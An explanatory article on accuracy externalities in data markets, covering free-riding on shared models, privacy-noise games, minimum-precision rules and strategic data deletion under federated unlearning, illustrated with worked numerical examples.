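# Accuracy Externalities in Data Markets: How One User's Choice to Sell or Withhold Data Affects a Shared Model

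## How one person's data affects everyone who uses a shared model

A shared model is a statistical estimate or machine-learning model trained on many people's pooled data and then used for, or on, those people. In a medical study, for example, patients supply their records, and the resulting treatment may later help them. Mobile networks also use their customers' usage logs to forecast traffic. The quality of the result depends on how many people contribute data, so each person's decision affects everyone else who relies on the model. Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. An accuracy externality is the effect that one person's decision about their data has on the shared model's accuracy for other people.

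People who sell their data let a buyer use it in exchange for money or a free service. The buyer is the company, hospital or researcher that trains the model. People who withhold their data refuse from the start, while those who delete it make the buyer remove it after training. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to deletion, and Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, take that right to cover the trained model as well as the stored records. On that reading, honouring the right requires machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of deleted data from a trained model, preferably without retraining it from scratch.

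Selling data can harm the seller even when it takes no effort. *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) gives two examples: a patient who fears that her biometric data will raise her insurance premiums, and an online user whose film ratings might reveal her politics. The privacy cost is the loss a person assigns to having their data used. In the paper's model, person i bears a total cost of c_i(λ_i) + f(λ). The privacy cost c_i depends only on λ_i, the precision of the data person i provides. The cost of an inaccurate estimate, f, depends on λ, the list of everyone's choices. Han and colleagues add a payment and a weight θ_i for how much person i minds a loss of accuracy. A seller with θ_i above zero is an accuracy-aware user, who also uses the shared model and so loses when its accuracy falls. A seller with θ_i at zero considers only the price and her own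 privacy, so she has no reason to care what other sellers do.

Selling data usually makes a shared model more accurate for its other users, while withholding data usually has the opposite effect. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so each additional measurement reduces the error. An extra record does not make the pooled estimate worse on average unless the data has some defect, such as noise that the seller added and the buyer fails to allow for, or sellers who are unlike the people the model serves.

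### Accuracy as a public good

Economists define a public good as one that is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). Street lighting is a public good, while a kilogram of rice has neither property.

Accuracy is clearly non-rival. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the observation that any number of firms can use the same location history or medical record at once. The same is true of the trained model. Jones and Tonetti point out that an algorithm trained on a given amount of driving data can run in one car or a million. Ioannidis and Loiseau (2013) drew the link to public goods because one individual's contribution benefits everyone else in the game. *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data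 Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) builds a model of population averages on this link.

It is less certain that a shared model is non-excludable. Anyone can use a published medical finding, but a company can require a login to use its model. A non-rival good with restricted access is a club good, like a film in a cinema. Restricting access lets the buyer reward data contributors with use of the model instead of money. In most of the basic theory, and in the example below, everyone can use the model.

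When people can use a shared model without contributing data, they have a reason to free-ride, which means benefiting from the accuracy that other people's data provides while withholding their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates free-riding with two neighbours, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station never goes on air. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice.

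Contributions to a data pool stop too early, but they do not collapse completely. Unlike a radio station, which either exists or does not, an estimate can be more or less accurate, and the first few records improve it a great deal. Chessa and colleagues prove that "nobody contributes" cannot be an equilibrium in their model, because with no data the error is infinite and any one person would gain by supplying some. They add that this still holds when the error is finite, as long as having no estimate is worse for a person than the loss of privacy.

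### One hundred users and an average

Suppose 100 people use a model that averages the data they sell, and its error is 1/k when k of them sell. Each unit of error lowers every user's payoff by 100, so every user loses 100/k, whether or not she sold. Each seller also loses 1 from reduced privacy. For now, the buyer pays nothing for the data.

If k others already sell their data, a person who also sells cuts her own error cost from 100/k to 100/(k+1), a gain of 100/(k(k+1)). When nine others sell, the gain is 100/90, or 1.11, which is more than the privacy cost of 1, so she sells. When ten others sell, the gain is 100/110, or 0.91, so she keeps her data. In equilibrium, therefore, ten people sell and ninety free-ride, and the sellers could be any ten of the hundred.

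Everyone then bears an error cost of 10, or 1,000 across the group, and the ten sellers each bear a privacy cost of 1, for a total of 1,010. The social optimum is the set of choices with the largest total benefit, counting everyone's accuracy and everyone's privacy cost. Here that means minimizing 10,000/k + k, which is smallest at k = 100, where the total is 100 + 100 = 200. Even the free-riders would prefer this, because each bears a cost of 10 in equilibrium but would bear only 2 if all 100 people sold.

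The gap is widest at the point where people stop selling. An eleventh seller would gain 0.91 and give up 1, a net loss of 0.09. The other 99 users would gain 0.91 each, about 90 in total, but she ignores this because none of it comes to her. An informal agreement to sell would not hold by itself either, because a person who quietly withholds while the other 99 sell bears 1.01 instead of 2.

The price of anarchy measures this kind of waste as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (2021) notes that the two can differ widely in general but coincide in its regression game, where all equilibria have the same cost. If nobody randomizes their choice, every equilibrium here has ten sellers, so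 both ratios are 1,010/200, or about 5.

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) gives general formulas for these numbers. It studies m parties who all want to estimate the same mean, where each data point has variance σ² and costs c. In the paper, c is the cost of collecting a point, and a party may collect many, but the arithmetic is the same. If the parties pool their data, they collect σ/√c points in total at equilibrium, and the group's total cost is σ√c(m+1). The lowest achievable total cost is 2σ√(mc). Setting σ² = 100, c = 1 and m = 100 gives the same 10 points, equilibrium cost of 1,010 and lowest cost of 200.

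The equilibrium number of sellers, σ/√c, does not depend on the number of users, m. With 10,000 users instead of 100, ten people still sell, but the optimum rises to 1,000 sellers, and the total cost at equilibrium is about 50 times the cost at the optimum. As the number of users grows, each sale brings more total benefit, but the benefit to the seller stays the same.

The "ten, whatever the audience" result depends on the shape of the privacy cost. In the example, selling is all or nothing and the privacy cost is a flat 1. Chessa and colleagues instead let people choose how precise a value to reveal, and assume that the privacy cost of the first small amount of precision is close to zero. Everyone then contributes something. People still free-ride, and each person's contribution shrinks toward zero as the group grows, but accuracy no longer has a fixed ceiling. The estimate keeps improving,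 though more slowly than it would if people shared in full.

### Substitutes, complements and outside data

In the 100-user example, each person is less willing to sell when more of the others do. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. If each person were instead more willing to sell when others did, the choices would be strategic complements. Whether the choices are substitutes or complements determines how the price of data changes as a buyer signs people up.

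Diminishing returns make records substitutes for one another. The tenth record reduces the error from 1/9 to 1/10, while the hundredth reduces it from 1/99 to 1/100, about a hundredth as much. Models of data pooling generally include this effect. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), for example, assumes that the marginal value of samples from the same distribution falls toward zero as their number grows, while the cost of collecting each one stays the same.

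In federated learning, many participants train one model while keeping their raw data on their own machines. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that a participant who receives free data generates exactly that much less of its own. The same happens in the 100-user example. If the buyer gets four typical records from a public source, six people sell instead of ten, and if it gets ten, nobody sells. The error stays at 1/10 in both cases, and free records reduce it only from the eleventh onward. A buyer who supplements volunteers' data from elsewhere may mostly replace that data instead of adding to it.

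### What a buyer has to pay

A mechanism is the set of rules by which a buyer sets prices or rewards and users decide what to supply. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the designer publishes the rules in advance and recommends a way to behave. Two of their tests are useful throughout. First, the recommended behaviour should be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while the others comply. Second, nobody should be worse off taking part than working alone.

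The simplest mechanism is to offer everyone the same price. When 99 others sell, the last person's own gain in accuracy is 100/99 − 100/100, or 0.0101. The buyer must cover the rest of her privacy cost, so a price of about 0.99 per person is enough for everyone to sell. At that price she sells no matter what the others do, because her own gain is smallest when they all sell. The same calculation for other numbers of sellers shows that lower prices bring in fewer people.

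| People who sell | Lowest price that keeps them selling | Buyer's total outlay | Error cost per user | Total cost to all users, before payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 14.7 | 5 | 520 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 26.6 | 3.33 | 363 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 48.0 | 2 | 250 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 1 | 200 |

The last column leaves out payments because they only move money from buyer to seller. The price rises steeply at first and then levels off just under 1, the price the buyer would have to pay people who did not use the model. The sellers' own interest in accuracy therefore lowers the price a lot for a buyer who needs ten records, but hardly at all for one who needs a hundred. A buyer who offers everyone the same price also pays the ten people who would have sold for free.

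The standard economic remedy for an external benefit is a Pigouvian subsidy, which pays people an amount equal to the benefit their action brings to others. When everybody sells, the last sale is worth 0.0101 to each of the other 99 users, or 1.00 in total, so the subsidy is 1.00, slightly more than the minimum of 0.99. Han and colleagues interpret the payment in their mechanism as a Pigouvian subsidy that makes up for part of the benefit to others that sellers would otherwise ignore.

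A buyer may not want to pay that price. The 100 users together value error at 10,000, but suppose the buyer values it at only 1,000 because it can't charge users for better accuracy. The buyer's own cost, error plus outlay, is lowest at 30 sellers, so it would stop there. The total cost to users would then be 363, when 200 is possible. A market price can therefore reduce free-riding and still leave the model less accurate than its users would choose.

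### Leakage, and the harm buyers do one another

The literature on data markets uses "externality" for at least two other effects besides changes in a model's accuracy, and one sale can have all of these effects. A patient's record may make a diagnostic model more accurate for other patients. An insurer may also learn something about her brother from it, and if a second drug company buys the same record, the first loses the advantage it paid for.

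The insurer's inference about the brother is an example of a leakage externality, the effect of one person's data on what the buyer can infer about other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory of data markets around this effect. It measures the information leaked about a person as the reduction in the buyer's squared error when estimating that person's characteristics. The accuracy externality involves the same statistics, but leakage has the opposite sign because the person would prefer the estimate to be poor. *Together or Alone* (2017), a model of joint training, excludes leakage by assuming that each party's privacy loss depends only on its own privacy setting, even though accuracy depends on both parties' settings. The 100-user example relies on the same assumption.

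Leakage turns data sales into strategic complements. Once people like me have sold, the buyer already knows most of what my record would reveal about me, so I have less left to protect and will accept less for it. Prices therefore fall as more people sell, whereas they rise in the 100-user example. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that markets lead to too much data sharing, and they give conditions under which closing the market would leave people better off. They contrast this with other work, including Jones and Tonetti's, which holds that markets lead to too little sharing because so many could benefit from the data. Each position follows from a different externality, and a real market may contain both, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

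*The Economics of Social Data* (2020) combines the benefit and harm of other people's data in a single number, the data externality, which is the change in a consumer's surplus when everyone else shares their data and she withholds hers. If consumers learn nothing from one another's data, sharing only helps the producer work out what she will pay, so the externality is negative. If they do learn from it, the externality can be positive. Recent work still finds this leakage of information to the producer important. In *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026), a firm that discloses one customer's record changes the prices that similar customers face, but bears none of that cost.

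The harm to the first drug company differs because it falls on a buyer. Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, model marketplaces such as AWS Data Exchange, where sellers post fixed prices and any number of buyers can take a copy of the same dataset. A buyer's payoff is the data's value to it, minus the price and the harm from its rivals' purchases. The buyer cannot influence that harm, so it buys whatever gives it the most value net of price.

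An example in their proof shows how badly this can go. Each of ten buyers has a favourite dataset that brings it a net gain of 1, while any other dataset brings 0.95. When a buyer takes its favourite, each of the other nine loses 1/9. If all ten take their favourites, each gains 1 but loses 1 from its rivals' choices, so the total gain is zero. If each had taken another dataset, they would have gained 9.5 in total.

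Hossain and Chen's remedy is the Pigouvian idea with the sign changed. The platform estimates the harm each buyer causes and the harm it suffers, and charges it a fraction α of the difference. The charges sum to zero, so the platform keeps nothing. With α at 1 and accurate estimates, buying a favourite dataset in the example adds a charge of 1 for the harm it causes, which cancels the buyer's gain, and every buyer switches. In general, the equilibrium with n buyers falls short of the best possible total by at most n(1−α), plus a term for errors in the platform's estimates. The main weakness is that the platform would need to estimate how much each firm's purchase hurts each of its competitors.

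*A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that externalities among buyers can be positive when the buyers collaborate. It mentions externalities among sellers only as a possible research topic, although the literature on them was already more than ten years old. Hossain and Chen distinguish externalities among buyers from those among sellers. They note that a person's data loses value when others sell similar data, and they call this important but leave it for future work. Sellers in their model have no decision to make, because each posts a price and cannot refuse a sale.

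## Users who add noise to their data before sharing it

A person who dislikes revealing a record can share a less precise version instead of withholding it. A patient might let a hospital release her blood pressure with random noise added, or a survey respondent might give an income range instead of a figure. More noise protects the person's privacy better but makes the record less useful to everyone who relies on the shared model.

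Ioannidis and Loiseau modelled the choice of how much noise to add as a game in 2013, and Chessa and colleagues studied its simplest case, in which a buyer estimates a population average. Each person's true value differs from that average by a random amount with variance σ², and person i adds independent noise with variance σ_i². The precision of the revealed data is the inverse of the total variance, λ_i = 1/(σ² + σ_i²). It ranges from 0, which is equivalent to withholding the data, to 1/σ², when the person adds no noise.

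The buyer averages the records, weighting each in proportion to its precision. The expected squared error is then 1/Λ, where Λ is the sum of everyone's precisions. Each person chooses her precision λ_i to minimize her privacy cost c_i plus the shared error cost f.

In the full version of the game, the buyer fits a linear regression that predicts a private value, such as cholesterol, from public features such as age and weight. Precision weighting then becomes generalized least squares, the standard regression method for records of unequal quality. This requires the buyer to know how precise each record is. Gast, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) defend this assumption in *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources*, an extended version of the 2013 paper, by citing a hospital that stores the records and adds the noise itself, at the level each patient chooses.

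### Why the game has one equilibrium that matters

The proof uses a single function for the whole group:

Φ(λ) = c_1(λ_1) + … + c_n(λ_n) + f(λ)

If one person changes her precision while the others keep theirs, her privacy cost and the error cost change, but everyone else's privacy cost stays the same. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as her own total cost, which makes it what game theorists call a potential. When Φ is at its minimum, no one can lower her total cost by changing only her own precision.

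Gast and colleagues assume that privacy costs are convex (each extra unit of precision adds at least as much privacy cost as the one before) and that extra data brings diminishing returns. Φ is then bowl-shaped wherever the error is finite, so it has a single lowest point, which is the only equilibrium with a finite error. If users start with enough data to fit the model and take turns choosing their best response, they will end up at this equilibrium, because each move lowers Φ.

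Equilibria with infinite error can also exist. A regression with two or more coefficients needs records from at least two different kinds of people. If nobody else supplies data, one person's record is not enough to fit the model, so she has no reason to supply it. Gast and colleagues call these equilibria trivial. They cannot occur when the buyer only wants an average.

Trivial equilibria make the price of anarchy infinite, so Gast and colleagues use the price of stability, the ratio for the best equilibrium. Even the best equilibrium is wasteful because the group's total cost includes the error cost n times, once for each user, while the potential Φ includes it only once. Users therefore choose the precision that would be ideal if only one of them used the model.

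### One hundred users who choose their own noise

Suppose each of 100 people chooses the precision λ_i of the record she shares, where a record without added noise has a precision of 1. Her privacy loss is λ_i² and her loss from the model's error is 1/Λ, where Λ is the total precision of all the records. Increasing her precision slightly raises her privacy loss by 2λ_i per unit and lowers her loss from error by 1/Λ² per unit. In equilibrium these are equal. Everyone chooses the same precision λ, so Λ = 100λ and 2λ = 1/(100λ)², which gives λ = 0.037 and an error of 0.27.

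The social optimum counts the benefit of each person's precision to all 100 users, so 2λ = 100/(100λ)². Each person then supplies a precision of 0.171, and the error is 0.058. The total cost is 27.3 in equilibrium and 8.8 at the optimum, so the price of stability is about 3.1. Forcing people to reveal everything would cut the error to 0.01 but leave users far worse off than free-riding does, because the total cost would rise to 101, nearly all of it lost privacy.

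A buyer who cares only about accuracy would measure the loss differently. *Together or Alone* defines the price of privacy as the share of the possible accuracy gain from pooling data that the parties give up in equilibrium. The definition is for two organizations, but the same calculation works here. The error is 1 for a person relying on her own clean record, 0.01 with full pooling, and 0.27 in equilibrium, so the price of privacy is 26%. At the social optimum, it would be 5%.

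The buyer could reach the optimum with a Pigouvian subsidy of 0.339 per unit of precision, which equals the benefit to the other 99 users. Each user would then supply 0.171 units. The buyer would spend 5.8 in total, and the users' total cost before payments would fall by 18.5.

*Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* gives a general upper bound on the price of anarchy, n^(q/(p+q)), for n users. Doubling the precision of a user's data multiplies their privacy cost by at least 2^p, and doubling the variance of the estimate multiplies the error cost by 2^q. With p = 2 and q = 1, the bound for 100 users is 4.64, compared with an actual ratio of 3.11. As the number of users grows, the actual ratio in this example approaches two-thirds of the bound, so the bound is a little loose but grows at the right rate. Multiplying the number of users by 1,000 multiplies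 the actual ratio by about 10.

### How slowly the error falls

With n users instead of 100, the equilibrium error in the example is 1.26/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many users. If precision stayed fixed, the error would fall as 1/n, and doubling the number of users would halve it. At equilibrium, 10,000 free-riding users reach only the accuracy that 100 users would have at their social optimum.

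For identical users with a privacy cost of λ^p, *Asymptotic Degradation* shows that the error cost falls as n^(−q(p−1)/(p+q)). The table applies this to estimating an average with q = 1.

| Privacy cost | Error with 100 users | Error with 10,000 users | Users needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |
| λ² | 0.27 | 0.058 | 8 times as many |
| λ³ | 0.13 | 0.013 | 4 times as many |
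| λ¹⁰ | 0.028 | 0.0007 | 2.3 times as many |
| None: precision fixed at 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Twice as many |

With linear costs, people stop adding precision once total precision reaches 1, however large the group is. The earlier all-or-nothing example had the same kind of ceiling, at ten sellers.

The result also holds when users differ, under several assumptions. Each user's features are drawn independently from a finite list of types, which vary enough to identify every coefficient. Users know how common each type is but not which type each other user has. Privacy costs are increasing and convex, lie between two fixed functions, and rise with at least the power p_min and at most the power p_max. The error cost then falls at least as fast as the formula gives for p_min. If p_min is above 1, the error goes to zero, though always more slowly than it would with data of fixed precision.

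One advantage of linear costs is that the right people contribute. *Asymptotic Degradation* proves that precision is then distributed across types of people in the proportions a statistician would choose when designing an experiment, so people whose data the experiment would not need supply nothing. Steeper costs distribute precision more evenly and waste some of it. In the paper's cubic regression on values from −10 to 10, users at zero supply the most precision when p is 1.2 or 3, although the ideal experiment would collect no data from them.

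The realistic row of the table depends on how people value privacy, and small changes in that assumption matter a lot. A common measure of privacy is differential privacy, which *Together or Alone* uses as one of its two examples of privacy protection. It requires that changing one record multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual method adds noise with a spread proportional to 1/ε. When this noise is large, the precision of a record is roughly proportional to ε². A privacy cost that rises as ε⁴ therefore matches the λ² row, while one that rises as ε² matches the linear row, where the error never falls. A cost proportional to ε grows as the square root of precision, which is not convex, so the proof of a unique equilibrium no longer applies.

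*Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces* (2026) lets data owners choose whether to take part and set ε directly. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists when the marginal benefit of sharing diminishes. It finds the equilibrium by checking every possible set of participants, which is practical because these markets typically have only two or three participants.

### Setting a minimum precision

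Chessa and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no payment. The buyer refuses any record below a minimum precision, η. People can still withhold their data, but they can no longer submit a record that is mostly noise.

This works because, in the original equilibrium, contributing lowers each user's error cost by more than it raises her privacy cost. In the 100-user example, each person supplies a precision of 0.037 at a privacy cost of 0.0014. If she withheld her data, her error cost would rise by 0.0027, about twice as much. She stops at 0.037 because a little more precision would add more to her privacy cost than it would take off her error cost, but she would still rather supply somewhat more than supply nothing. The buyer can raise the minimum until she no longer gains from contributing, which happens just below 0.0466. Everyone then supplies the minimum, the error falls by 21%,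 and every user is better off than before.

If the minimum is any higher, some people drop out:

| Minimum precision | People who contribute | Error | Total cost to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.271 | 27.3 |
| 0.0465 | 100 | 0.215 | 21.7 |
| 0.06 | 68 | 0.245 | 24.8 |
| 0.08 | 44 | 0.284 | 28.7 |
| 0.171 (social optimum) | 14 | 0.418 | 42.2 |

Setting the minimum at the socially optimal precision makes the estimate much worse, because only 14 people agree to it. In this example, a minimum improves the estimate as long as it is less than about twice the precision people would have supplied anyway. Above that, the buyer would do better with no minimum.

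Even the best minimum improves accuracy only by a constant factor, so the error still falls at the same slow rate as the group grows. For a privacy cost of λ^k, Chessa and colleagues find that this minimum divides the error in a large group by k^(1/(k+1)), which is 1.26 for k = 2 and never exceeds about 1.32. Extending the formula to linear costs (k = 1), where free-riding does the most damage, gives a factor of 1. The minimum doesn't help there because the privacy cost of a person's contribution almost exactly equals its benefit to her.

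A required minimum also works less well when some people value privacy more than others. Suppose 99 people have a privacy cost of λ² and one person has a cost of 1.9λ². To keep her in, the buyer has to lower the minimum to 0.0376, which gives an error of 0.266, barely below the 0.272 it would get with no minimum. If the buyer lets her leave, it can require 0.0468 from the other 99 and reduce the error to 0.216. Chessa and colleagues conjecture that the best minimum is the highest one that keeps everybody in, but that fails here if the buyer is willing to lose a contributor.

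Competing firms may need more noise in their data before they will share it. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) studies a platform that pools reports from competing firms and sends the combined estimate back to them. The paper proves that adding privacy noise to the reports can induce the firms to share voluntarily, so a strict minimum precision requirement could drive such firms away.

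### When a noisy record makes the model worse

With the weights described so far, a noisy record is less useful than a clean one but never harmful. Plain averaging is different. Suppose a buyer has k clean records, each with variance 1, so the error of their average is 1/k. It then adds one record with variance v and gives all k + 1 records equal weight. The error becomes (k + v)/(k + 1)², which is larger than 1/k when k(k + v) > (k + 1)². This simplifies to

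v > 2 + 1/k

With ten clean records, the threshold is a variance of 2.1. Adding a record as noisy as those in the 100-user equilibrium, with a variance of 27, would raise the error from 0.10 to 0.31 for every user of the model.

With precision weighting, the error after adding the record is 1/(k + 1/v). This is below 1/k however large v is, so the extra record always reduces the error, even if only slightly. In the same example, the error would fall from 0.1000 to 0.0996.

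The weights do not need to be exact. If the noisy record gets weight w and the average of the clean ones gets 1 − w, the error is (1 − w)²/k + w²v. This stays below 1/k as long as w is less than 2/(1 + kv), which is twice the ideal weight, so a noisy sale degrades the shared model only if the buyer gives the record more weight than that. The result assumes the noise averages to zero, unlike the bias that arises when sellers differ from the people the model serves.

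An accuracy-aware user would rather withhold a harmful record than give it away for free, because sharing it would reduce her privacy and make her own model worse. But a seller who doesn't use the model and gets a flat price per record, regardless of its precision, will add as much noise as the buyer allows. If the buyer pays for precision instead, sellers have a reason to overstate it, which leads to the same excessive weights. Gast and colleagues leave open whether any estimation method would make honest reporting an equilibrium.

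Even without payment, a user can harm the shared model if her record has the same weight however much noise she adds. *Asymptotic Degradation* describes this problem for ordinary least squares, the regression counterpart of plain averaging. One person with a very high privacy cost can make the error arbitrarily large, while generalized least squares gives her record almost no weight. The problem arises only when users' privacy costs differ. When users estimating an average all have the same privacy cost, they choose the same precision and the two methods give the same answer.

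By Aitken's theorem, generalized least squares has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased method when the noise in the data is fixed. This can fail when people choose their own noise, because the buyer's method affects how much they add. Ioannidis and Loiseau claimed in 2013 that generalized least squares remained optimal for all privacy costs, but Gast and colleagues corrected this in the later version. They show that it remains optimal if everyone's privacy cost is proportional to the same power of precision, even if the constant differs between people. In other cases, a buyer can sometimes do better by deliberately using slightly wrong weights.

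A simple case with two users shows why. One always supplies a precision of 1, while the other has a privacy cost of 0.64 per unit. With ideal weights, the second user supplies 0.25 and the error is 0.80. If the buyer announces that it will shift the weights by 0.1 from their ideal values, noise damages the estimate more. The second user therefore supplies 0.34, and the error falls to 0.784 despite the worse weights. The improvements in Gast and colleagues' own examples are also very small. Gast and colleagues prove a limit on how much a buyer can gain this way, and they believe the true limit is even lower.

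## Users who withdraw data from a model already trained

A person who deletes her data after training knows more than one who withholds it from the start. She has seen how good the model is, and she may have learned that her data is unusual, which makes her privacy loss larger. Deletion also requires someone to remove the data's influence from the model. *Strategic Data Revocation in Federated Unlearning* (Ding, Wei and Berry, 2023) treats the decision to delete as a game.

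The setting is federated learning, in which raw data stays on users' own devices. When some users delete data, the others keep training on the remaining data until the model settles at a new optimum. This is usually quicker than starting again, since the optimum may not have moved far, but the users who stayed have to do the extra training.

### What each user weighs up

Each user i has already contributed some data, and now chooses how many units, d_i, to leave in. Everyone chooses at the same time. Her payoff is

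U_i = ln(D + ε_i) − c_i d_i − θ_i d_i R_i

The first term is the model's performance, which depends on D, the total data that users leave in. Performance is logarithmic, so each doubling of the data improves it by the same amount. The independence index ε_i acts like ε_i units of data that nobody can delete. If a user's index is zero, a model with no data is infinitely bad for that user.

The second term is her privacy cost. The cost per unit, c_i, is her concern for privacy multiplied by how unusual her data is.

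The third term is the work of unlearning. R_i adds up, over the other users, the share of data each one deletes multiplied by the square of that data's uniqueness. Unusual data pulls the model further from where it would otherwise be, so removing it takes more rounds of training. A user trains on her remaining data in every round, so her work is proportional to d_i and falls to zero if she deletes everything.

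One more unit of data improves the model by 1/(D + ε_i) for user i and costs her c_i + θ_i R_i. She is satisfied when the two are equal, so her best response is

d_i = 1/(c_i + θ_i R_i) − ε_i − (data the others leave in)

In effect, each user has a target for the total amount of data and keeps enough of her own to make up whatever the others leave short. She deletes everything if the others' data already exceeds the target, and nothing if the shortfall is more than she has.

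### Three users who can delete for free

Suppose unlearning costs nothing. Ana, Ben and Cleo have each put 10 units of data into the model. Their independence indexes are zero, and their privacy costs per unit are 1/8, 1/15 and 1/25, so their targets for the total are 8, 15 and 25 units.

Cleo cannot reach 25 even with all her data, so she leaves in all 10 units. Ben leaves in 5, bringing the total to 15. That is already more than Ana wants, so she deletes all her data and free-rides. Ding and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique when unlearning is free, users hold equal amounts of data, and no two users have the same value of 1/c_i − ε_i.

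Cleo's and Ben's choices are one-for-one strategic substitutes. If Cleo deleted 3 units, Ben would leave in 3 more and the total would still be 15. This holds only while Ben has more data he could leave in. If Cleo deleted all 10 units, Ben would leave in all of his, and the total would drop to 10.

The social optimum counts the benefit of each unit of data to all three users, so a unit is worth 3/D instead of 1/D. Ben and Cleo should then leave in all their data, and Ana should leave in 4 units, which brings D to 24 and makes 3/D equal to her privacy cost of 1/8.

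| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total data | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 7.39 |
| Equilibrium if deletion is all or nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 7.92 |
| Social optimum | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 7.97 |

Ana's payoff would be slightly lower at the optimum (2.68) than in equilibrium (2.71), so she wouldn't agree to the optimum without payment. A Pigouvian subsidy of 1/12 for every unit of data left in would achieve the optimum at a cost of 2. A buyer who knew everyone's privacy cost could achieve it for about 0.58 by paying Ana 1/12 per unit, Ben just over 1/40 per unit and Cleo nothing.

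### Why a right to delete part of one's data can backfire

Allowing partial deletion can lower users' combined payoff, even though nobody has to use the option and it lets someone who would otherwise delete everything leave some data in. In the table's example, if Ben must choose between 0 and 10 units, leaving in all 10 raises the total from 10 to 20, which is worth ln 2, or 0.693, to him. His privacy cost is 0.667, so he stays. Banning partial deletion lowers Ben's payoff by 0.05 and raises Ana's and Cleo's by 0.29 each.

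This result is sensitive to Ben's privacy cost, though. If it were 1/14 per unit instead of 1/15, his total privacy cost from staying would be 0.714, and he would delete everything. The total would then be 10 units with the ban and 14 without it, and the ban would leave all three users worse off. In this example, a ban keeps Ben's data in the model only if he would have left in at least 4.4 of his 10 units without it.

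Ding and colleagues compare the effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes journeys slower because each driver picks the route that is best for himself. Ben gains from the extra option, but when users are identical, everyone can lose, as drivers can in the paradox. For example, suppose three people like Cleo each have 10 units and a privacy cost of 1/25. If deletion is all or nothing, all of them stay and each gets 3.00. If they can delete part of their data and do so equally, each leaves 8.33 units in and gets 2.89.

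When there are unlearning costs, allowing partial deletion can in general raise, lower or not change both the amount of data that remains and users' payoffs. In one of the paper's simulations, nine of ten users preferred allowing partial deletion and one preferred banning it.

### How one exit sets off others

Unlearning costs have the opposite effect from free-riding. When one user deletes data, another user's data becomes more valuable to her, but her share of the unlearning work also grows, and she can avoid that work by leaving. If the second effect is stronger, deletions become strategic complements, meaning that each one gives the remaining users more reason to delete.

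Differentiating the best response shows when this happens. A user i who is leaving in part of her data follows user j if

θ_i ℓ_j² / d_j^max > (c_i + θ_i R_i)²

Here ℓ_j is the uniqueness of j's data and d_j^max is the amount j originally contributed. The paper gives a different inequality, which does not follow from its own best-response formula. Under both inequalities, imitation is more likely when j's data is unusual and most of it is still in the model.

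Ding and colleagues illustrate a cascade with ten simulated users. At first, user 9 deleted nothing, users 8 and 10 deleted part of their data, and the other seven deleted everything. The researchers then made user 9's data 50 times as unusual, which multiplies the work of unlearning any given share of it by 2,500. This time user 9 deleted part of its data and users 8 and 10 deleted all of theirs, leaving only the rest of user 9's data in the model. A 50-fold change is extreme, so the simulation shows that a cascade is possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

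Even a partial deletion can lead both users to withdraw completely. Suppose Dan and Eva each have 10 units of data, a privacy cost of 1/40 per unit and an independence index of 10. If either deletes everything, the other incurs an unlearning cost of 0.1 for each unit left in, and partial deletions impose proportionally smaller costs. While both leave everything in, neither wants to change. Now suppose Dan deletes 1.5 units by mistake. Eva's best response is to cut her data to 6.5 units. Dan's best response to that is to keep only 0.2 units, after which Eva deletes everything and so does Dan. If Dan had deleted only half a unit, Eva would have kept all her data and he would have restored his. The tipping point is a deletion of about 1.1 units. Without unlearning costs, each would leave all their data in, regardless of what the other did.

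### Several equilibria, and a search that goes in circles

"Everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are both equilibria for Dan and Eva. Each gets 3.15 if they both stay and 2.30 if they both leave, but someone who expects the other to leave does best by leaving too. In general, both equilibria exist when every user's independence index is low enough for the first of these conditions and high enough for the second:

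- Everyone stays: ε_i ≤ 1/c_i − (all the data originally contributed)
- Everyone leaves: ε_i ≥ 1/(c_i + θ_i × the sum of the other users' ℓ_j²)

Both can hold if unlearning is costly, privacy costs are small and users hold little data. A buyer in this position might only need to persuade each user that the others will stay.

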